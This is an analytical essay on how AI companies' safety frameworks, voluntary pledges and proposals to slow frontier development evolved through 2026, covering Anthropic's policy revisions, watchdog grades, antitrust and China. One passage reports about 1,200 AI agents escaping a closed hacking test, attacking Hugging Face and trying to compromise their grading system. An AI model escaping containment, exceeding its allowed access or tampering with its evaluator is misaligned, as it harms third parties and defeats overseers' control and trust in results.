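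In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed what it had hoped its safety policy would achieve. It had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model, and that other companies would introduce similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the necessary safeguards became too difficult for one company.

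Other companies followed, as hoped. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had a framework, according to Williams and Freund.

Amodei thinks published safety techniques and the preferences of recruits both help drive a race to the top. In his view, the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead. But he admits that a company that stays ahead to strengthen this effect also speeds up the whole field.

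Safety policies spread partly through imitation and partly because governments were asking for similar things. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and protect unreleased weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

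Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Nine of the eleven companies published theirs after the summit, several close to the deadline. Many of these frameworks follow Anthropic's design, so the companies probably copied the content from Anthropic and timed publication in response to governments. OpenAI's framework is better evidence of imitation because it came out five months before the summit.

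Some companies followed neither the example nor the pledge. Mistral and Z.ai signed in Seoul, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging each of them to publish a full safety framework. California and the European Union now require frontier developers to have one, so new frameworks are now weak evidence of voluntary imitation.

### What companies did after their White House pledges

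Sixteen companies had signed the White House pledges by July 2024, making eight commitments each, but the pledges had no penalties and no system for checking who kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checked what the companies had disclosed against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal employees.

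For each company and indicator, two researchers separately searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if the researchers found public evidence that it had done what it promised. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%, but several of them barely develop models of their own, so some of the promises hardly applied to them. The Forum members' higher scores contrast with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which dirtier companies were more likely to join.

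Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats.

A company with a low score may still have protected its weights well. Companies have good reason to keep some defences secret, and the pledge didn't require them to publish any. But every indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

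All sixteen companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Reporting a model's abilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies more reliably kept promises that also helped them sell their products than promises that mostly benefited others.

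The study can't show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour, because it doesn't compare what they did with what they would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to publish a progress report, for instance after six months, that includes what it changed because of its pledge.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety framework included an exception for less careful rivals from the start. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another company had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It promised to press the US government to regulate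 the danger if it did so.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly.

These clauses can give a rival a reason to be careful, even though they sound like loopholes. For example, a safeguard might cost each of two companies $100 million a year. Each company that uses it would reduce a danger they share, and that reduction would be worth $70 million a year to each of them.

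| Who uses the safeguard | First company's yearly result | Rival's yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +$40 million | +$40 million |
| Only the first company | −$30 million | +$70 million |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

If the first company promises to use the safeguard unconditionally, the rival earns more by not using it. If the first company will stop using it unless the rival joins in, the rival earns $40 million by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies use the same kind of threat to hold each other to a slower pace.

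The threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. If one wrongly concludes that the other has cut its protections, it cuts its own, and the other may then do the same. Such mistakes are likely with model weight security, because most companies in the White House study had published nothing about it.

The outcome also depends on where the companies start. If both promise to use the safeguard unless the other doesn't, they start with it and can keep it, but if both promise to use it only once the other does, neither begins. One company could break the deadlock by going first. If its rival took six months to follow, the first company would lose $15 million and then gain $40 million a year. Williams and Freund describe a change in the starting point of Anthropic's policy. The old policy started from strong future safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals fell short,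 while the new one starts lower and adds stronger safeguards if rivals have them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic introduced that new approach on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The new version dropped language from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

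| Question | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic pauses, unless a careless rival triggers the exception | No general promise to pause |
| How far ahead does the policy set safeguards? | Two levels beyond current models | One level, with the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the industry |
| What if a rival has a better safeguard? | No specific promise | A significant effort to match it, if the cost is similar |
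| What does Anthropic publish about risk? | Mainly reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its unilateral commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and reporting how it monitors its own models. Security at about SL4 has moved to the industry recommendations, and the two remaining promises to delay development both depend on competitors' positions.

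Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is the clearest attempt to build a race to the top into a company's own rules. Under it, a competitor that invents a cheap and effective defence also improves Anthropic's defences. But the promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor's safeguards work better, and Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to catch up. For the promise to help protect model weights, companies would have to disclose much more about their security.

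Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, in a way that a published report can't. They also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but hoped they would adopt similar risk reports. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

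One argument for Anthropic's revised policy is that the old exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

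The main harm, according to thezvi, is a loss of trust. He welcomes Anthropic's openness about promises it wasn't going to keep, but he thinks people had relied on them, and that coordination between companies and with governments will now be harder. Rivals will also be less likely to believe a company's promise to slow down if it has already withdrawn one.

### What happened after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pause commitment. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one revision in April clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. A second revision that month strengthened outside checks by letting Anthropic's independent trust request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

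The July revision shows how security can conflict with accountability. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the complete risk reports, but Anthropic now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal cuts to the others. The company wants to limit access to highly sensitive information as it grows. This makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem and object.

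Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, which it doesn't treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports mixed results. The company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all 24 combinations of questions and filters tested.

Anthropic delayed a study of how much extreme security would reduce productivity, moving the first deadline from May to September to work on more immediate security improvements. It then built test environments for the study but left out the planned work on physical security. In October it retired a goal on keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles. It had done much of the work, but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended.

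The policy faced a more serious test on November 10, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research that speeds itself up. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had done.

The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. For example, if computing power and better methods had together multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Automated research also has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend has to seem likely to accelerate further.

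Under the old policy, a company that reached its highest research threshold without the required safeguards would have had to pause or invoke the exception for rivals. The policy now calls for security research, detailed records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and externally reviewed reports. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what else meeting the threshold entails. It is also considering a further update to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

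### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes its index twice a year to pressure companies through their reputations. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged the experts' grades. The experts used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to June 3. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans to keep control of AI that could threaten human survival.

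| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers, and that some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. It also found that the same four companies had moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Competition for defence contracts may have contributed to that change, but the institute's index doesn't test why it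 happened.

The scores show no clear trend. Six of the seven companies in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored higher a year later, and only xAI scored lower. Compared with December 2025, however, four companies' grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen. The institute has also changed its indicators between editions. A company can gain points for publishing more even as it abandons its most demanding promise, so its average score is weak evidence of whether it kept that promise.

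Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes other limits of the grading. Several panel members are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers knew less about them. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. These limits matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause promises, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies.

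The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for cases where companies depart from their own frameworks. It pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline of May 10, 2025 for a finished framework. xAI made no comment when the date passed and published one that August. In February 2026, the group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with its hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were needed only if such a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

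The OpenAI case shows that requiring companies by law to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to make vaguer promises, which are harder to enforce, or to keep their ambitions in a separate document. Anthropic has a separate framework for meeting its legal duties. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised that framework for containing no binding rules on models the company uses internally.

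### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Anthropic also justified version 3.0 by saying that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone.

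Tests are ambiguous. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that signs of faster progress pointed to less than a doubling of the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

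But uncertainty about a threshold doesn't explain why a company would drop the consequences of crossing it. In earlier unclear cases, Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which it could afford to do. Pausing as a precaution would have been far more expensive.

The argument about infeasible requirements is convincing for SL5, the highest security level, which RAND considers currently impossible. It is weaker for the pause commitment, because a company can always stop training a model, and the old policy called for a pause precisely when the company couldn't build the safeguards in time. Stopping hurts a company so much mainly because other companies continue.

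The political climate also matters because companies compete. If governments made every company pause, each could do so without falling behind. A company with no rivals would have much less need for such a law. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies themselves had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

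The dispute with the Pentagon is another possible explanation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on the day version 3.0 appeared. The ultimatum can't have prompted the rewrite, because Anthropic had set the accompanying safety goals by February 19, five days earlier. The longer dispute may have contributed to the company's view of the political climate, but it was about how the military could use Claude, while version 3.0 changed the conditions under which Anthropic would stop developing models.

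Competition therefore looks like the main reason Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, and two of its other reasons partly depend on competition. But the company was responding to a forecast, since its policy says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

Some policies were weakened for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between major rounds of safety tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work. In a log of its policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round three days late. In the same revision, it dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, saying they hadn't reached harmful levels of capability. Sixteen months later, it accused three Chinese companies of distilling its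 models on a large scale, which by then it had a strong commercial reason to fight.

Competition is also hard to tell apart from an ordinary wish to earn money sooner. Even a monopoly loses income when it delays a product. In Gan's main example, one company loses 2.75% of its value by delaying for a month, but would lose only 0.25% if it had no rivals. Real companies with large computing bills might lose much more than 0.25% even without rivals. Companies also look better if they blame rivals for a broken promise than if they admit that keeping it had become too expensive.

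Comparing the four companies that weakened their promises won't settle the question, because all of them faced strong rivals, poor tests and the same American politics at once. It would be more useful to watch one company as its circumstances change:

- If competition is the cause, a company with a clear lead should become more willing to delay. Anthropic has promised to do so, and if it ever has such a lead and finds reasons to continue anyway, competition was not the real obstacle.
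- If ambiguous tests are the cause, promises should become firmer as the tests improve. A company that knows it has crossed a threshold and still won't pause has some other reason.
- If politics is the cause, promises should recover when governments become more interested in safety, even while competition stays intense.
- If infeasibility is the cause, a company should keep every promise it can fulfil alone, including slow and expensive ones, such as a fixed share of spending on security.

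Board papers and early drafts would help too, especially if they estimated how many customers a pause would cost.

In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no pause commitment required it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it also adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. These decisions show that a company can slow down somewhat while its rivals continue. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because of those rivals, or because a longer one would have been expensive even without competition.

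A company that gave up a promise only because of its rivals should welcome rules that bind every competitor, so its response to such rules is a better test of its motives. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei responded by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting California's law and delaying Mythos. In November, he publicly proposed letting the government block risky training. If Congress takes up that proposal, Anthropic's position on exactly when the government could block a model will be stronger evidence of its motives than the reasons it gave for version 3.0.

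## Attempts to slow down together and the objection about China

A company loses much less by delaying when its rivals delay too. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for tools that could slow the whole field, and in September several chief executives called for a slower pace. Competition law was an obstacle, and critics objected that China wouldn't wait.

### From a staff letter to rival chief executives

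In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. Nearly all of them ran an unreleased OpenAI model. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and they also tried to compromise the system grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its own model in a structured evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on a new model called Astra.

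In a statement published on July 28, Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI replied that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

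On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

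Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with the government's help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

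Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did. For the second step, Amodei suggested checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A model that reached a certain capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance further.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk quickly backed the call. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse any of it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued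 that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models because nobody buys a dangerous product. That is a good argument about harm to customers, but it doesn't cover harm to anyone else.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the former Treasury official Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

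A delay that applies to every company also benefits whoever is ahead. If Anthropic leads by two months and every company waits three, Anthropic still leads by two months, and its rivals have lost three months in which they might have caught up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace when his company is winning. Altman's support is evidence against a purely selfish explanation, since OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue.

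### Four layers of controls and no speed limit

President Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown, but on September 29 he signed a voluntary agreement with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking other systems.
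2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The White House accord has no penalties, and nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of the accord's four layers specifically covers the theft of model weights or the screening of customers, so it adds little to the practices that matter most between states.

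Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race, because having an auditor confirm that a company's controls work doesn't reduce what the company gains by finishing earlier. In the main example, finishing a month earlier is still worth about 2.75% of the company's expected value.

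Audits could still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive, but competition would undo part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed. Racing companies would then have an incentive to raise the share of computing power they use for stronger models from 50% to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%. The accord mentions that its steps could later become law, which would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

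Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work, and it may leave out one way they could help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can hold each other to a slower pace if each soon discovers when the other cheats. An outside auditor could discover cheating, but the companies don't have to publish their auditors' findings, so a rival might never learn of it.

### How embedded evaluators spread

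Giving outside evaluators employee-like access is the clearest case in 2026 of one company copying another's safety practice. Amodei promised to do this, and Altman made the same promise almost immediately. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
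|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, and other evaluators on more limited terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports, but a right to narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

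OpenAI admitted more organisations, while Anthropic gave METR broader access. The blogger thezvi calls the original commitment excellent in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of useful evidence. When METR assessed in November how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

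Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they evaluate. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points to its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that size would give Accenture some reason to keep Anthropic happy, just as the New York garages that passed too many cars had reason to please their customers.

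The rapid spread of outside evaluators is good evidence that a race to the top can happen. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to admit them, and OpenAI adopted the idea while the two companies were competing fiercely. But OpenAI also had to win back trust after the Hugging Face attack, and the White House accord had already called for outside evaluators when OpenAI published its terms. Anthropic's example was probably one of several causes of OpenAI's decision.

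The practice is also cheap, which helped. If six evaluators cost Anthropic $2 million each a year, including the time of the staff who work with them, the total would be about 0.02% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. In Gan's example, a six-week delay costs a company nearly 4% of its value. OpenAI's willingness to copy the cheap practice is therefore weak evidence about whether it would copy a long delay.

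### Faster releases and Amodei's November proposals

The companies kept releasing stronger products. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented tools that let AI act more independently, including a new personal assistant. In November it released GPT-6.2, including a version of Astra, the model it had paused work on after the attack. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A Google manager had said in September that the company saw early signs of AI improving itself.

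None of this broke a promise, because neither the September statements nor the accord committed anyone to a particular speed. Amodei had also written that pacing didn't mean stopping training or technical progress. But a company could publicly back the call for a slowdown without changing its release plans.

Anthropic did not change its plans until November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. It then announced the six-week training delay and said it would hold back new frontier models from general release until it could detect misuse better. It had also moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

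On the same day, Amodei proposed five elements for a law:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training powerful models or using them internally.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A new model could not help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Regulators could block a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

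The waiting period is a larger change than anything in the White House accord because it limits speed directly and would apply to every American competitor. It is meant to give people time to study a model before that model speeds up the next round of research. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work.

Some critics want government to have much less power, and others want it to have much more. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most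 powerful AI first.

### Why an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel

Companies could agree on a waiting period without Congress, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to restrict output is among the clearest violations, because customers get less and usually pay more. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly postponed their next models, subscribers would wait longer for better models, whatever the companies' reasons.

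Nine days after Amodei's September essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit making this accusation on behalf of paying subscribers. A plaintiff can use four executives' praise for the same idea as evidence, though it doesn't necessarily mean they agreed on anything.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better model would be worth $5 more a month to each of 50 million subscribers. A two-month delay would cost subscribers $500 million. If the delay also lowered the chance of a $200 billion cyberattack by 1 percentage point, it would prevent $2 billion of expected damage. That benefit would be four times the subscribers' loss, but most of it may go to people who aren't customers, and a court concerned with competition might not count it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that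 competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

Lawyers disagree about how far this problem extends to AI. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies limited their own options by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated delayed releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also argues that the law protects restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs.

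Cooperation can also hold safety back. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust better than the law required, after they had worked together on the technology to do so. If AI companies set a common safety standard, each has to remain free to exceed it, or the agreement would prevent the race to the top that Amodei wants.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has invited the companies to bring him specific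 concerns. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

Part of the disagreement is about different kinds of cooperation. The government's 2014 assurance covered technical warnings about cyberattacks, and lawyers can fairly easily extend its reasoning to attacks on AI models. It doesn't necessarily cover agreements about development speed or release dates. Holland & Knight finds only partial protection in existing law, including a statute that encourages joint research, and thinks Congress might have to add more. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether companies need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout.

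A law requiring every company to wait would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that would refuse to join an agreement. Congress could instead grant an exemption that covers only safety tests and waiting periods, excludes prices and customers, and requires a government official at the meetings. Companies that mainly want safety should have little objection.

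### Would China keep going?

An American law can't bind Chinese developers. The objection about China is that Chinese developers would keep going if American companies slowed down, that the American lead is too short to survive the delay, and that losing it would be worse than the risks of moving fast. The objection justifies racing only if all three claims are true.

There are good reasons to expect China to continue. A country that is behind gains a lot if the leader waits, and outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is training. Amodei himself warns that an authoritarian government could sign an agreement and secretly break it. Beijing's first public reaction to his September essay was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI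 and keep the country out of global governance.

Chinese developers might not take the lead even if they kept going while American companies slowed down. They learn partly from American models, including through distillation, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. They also have far fewer advanced chips, and export controls could maintain that gap. The blogger thezvi accepts that a Chinese developer might catch up but doubts that it would then push the frontier much further by itself.

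China's choice may also depend on what the United States does. If China's government is told that the race will continue whatever it does, it has no reason to restrain its own companies. An offer to slow down together would give it a reason, provided each side could check that the other had slowed down. Amodei wants both talks with China and chip controls, though Beijing may see the controls as proof that the offer isn't sincere.

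### How long is the American lead?

Amodei thinks the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mozilla puts the gap for open-weight models at only 4.4 months, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If those numbers are right, a few long delays could use up the lead.

Others reply that most safety rules would barely slow anyone down. In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the most common demands, such as safety plans and outside tests, would add about 1% to 2% to the cost of training, while the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. A 2% increase would reduce that advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold.

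The cost estimate still looks reasonable for tests and audits, since Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture costs about 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The tenfold advantage is also plausible. In the analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei's projected output of computing power in 2026 is only 4% of Nvidia's, a 25-fold gap, but Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented American chips.

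However, an advantage in computing power doesn't translate directly into a lead. If computing power doubles every six months, a tenfold advantage equals about 20 months of growth, yet Chinese models trail by a year at most. Copying and better methods account for much of the difference.

The estimate also leaves out the most expensive precautions. Replacing a dozen insecure data centres could cost $24 billion, and a waiting period costs time rather than money. Gan's model gives a rough idea of the differences:

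| Precaution | Delay | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting 2% of research computing power to safety rules | About 3 days | 1% |
| Anthropic's postponed training | 6 weeks | 15% |
| One 90-day wait, if all research stopped meanwhile | 3 months | 33% |
| Halving the computing power used for research | About 4 months | 46% |

The first and last rows come from Gan's 18-month takeoff, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. The third row is an upper limit, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. Even so, the table shows that both sides of the disagreement about China are partly right. The lead is long enough for reports, tests and audits, but several delays of months each might use it up unless China also slowed down or chip controls lengthened the lead.

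### Would losing the lead be worse than rushing?

Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead because the countries with the best AI can shape the rules for its use. An authoritarian government with a clear lead could use AI to watch its own citizens more closely and to threaten other countries. If its lead lasted, the damage might be irreversible. This risk is the strongest reason to think a slowdown could be harmful.

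A catastrophe could be permanent too, and it would also hurt the winner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown raises the chance of losing the lead from 10% to 25% but lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 6% to 3%. The slowdown is then the better choice if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe would kill most people will consider it at least that bad. The argument is usually about the probabilities, because people who consider such a catastrophe nearly impossible won't accept that a slowdown lowers the risk by 3 points.

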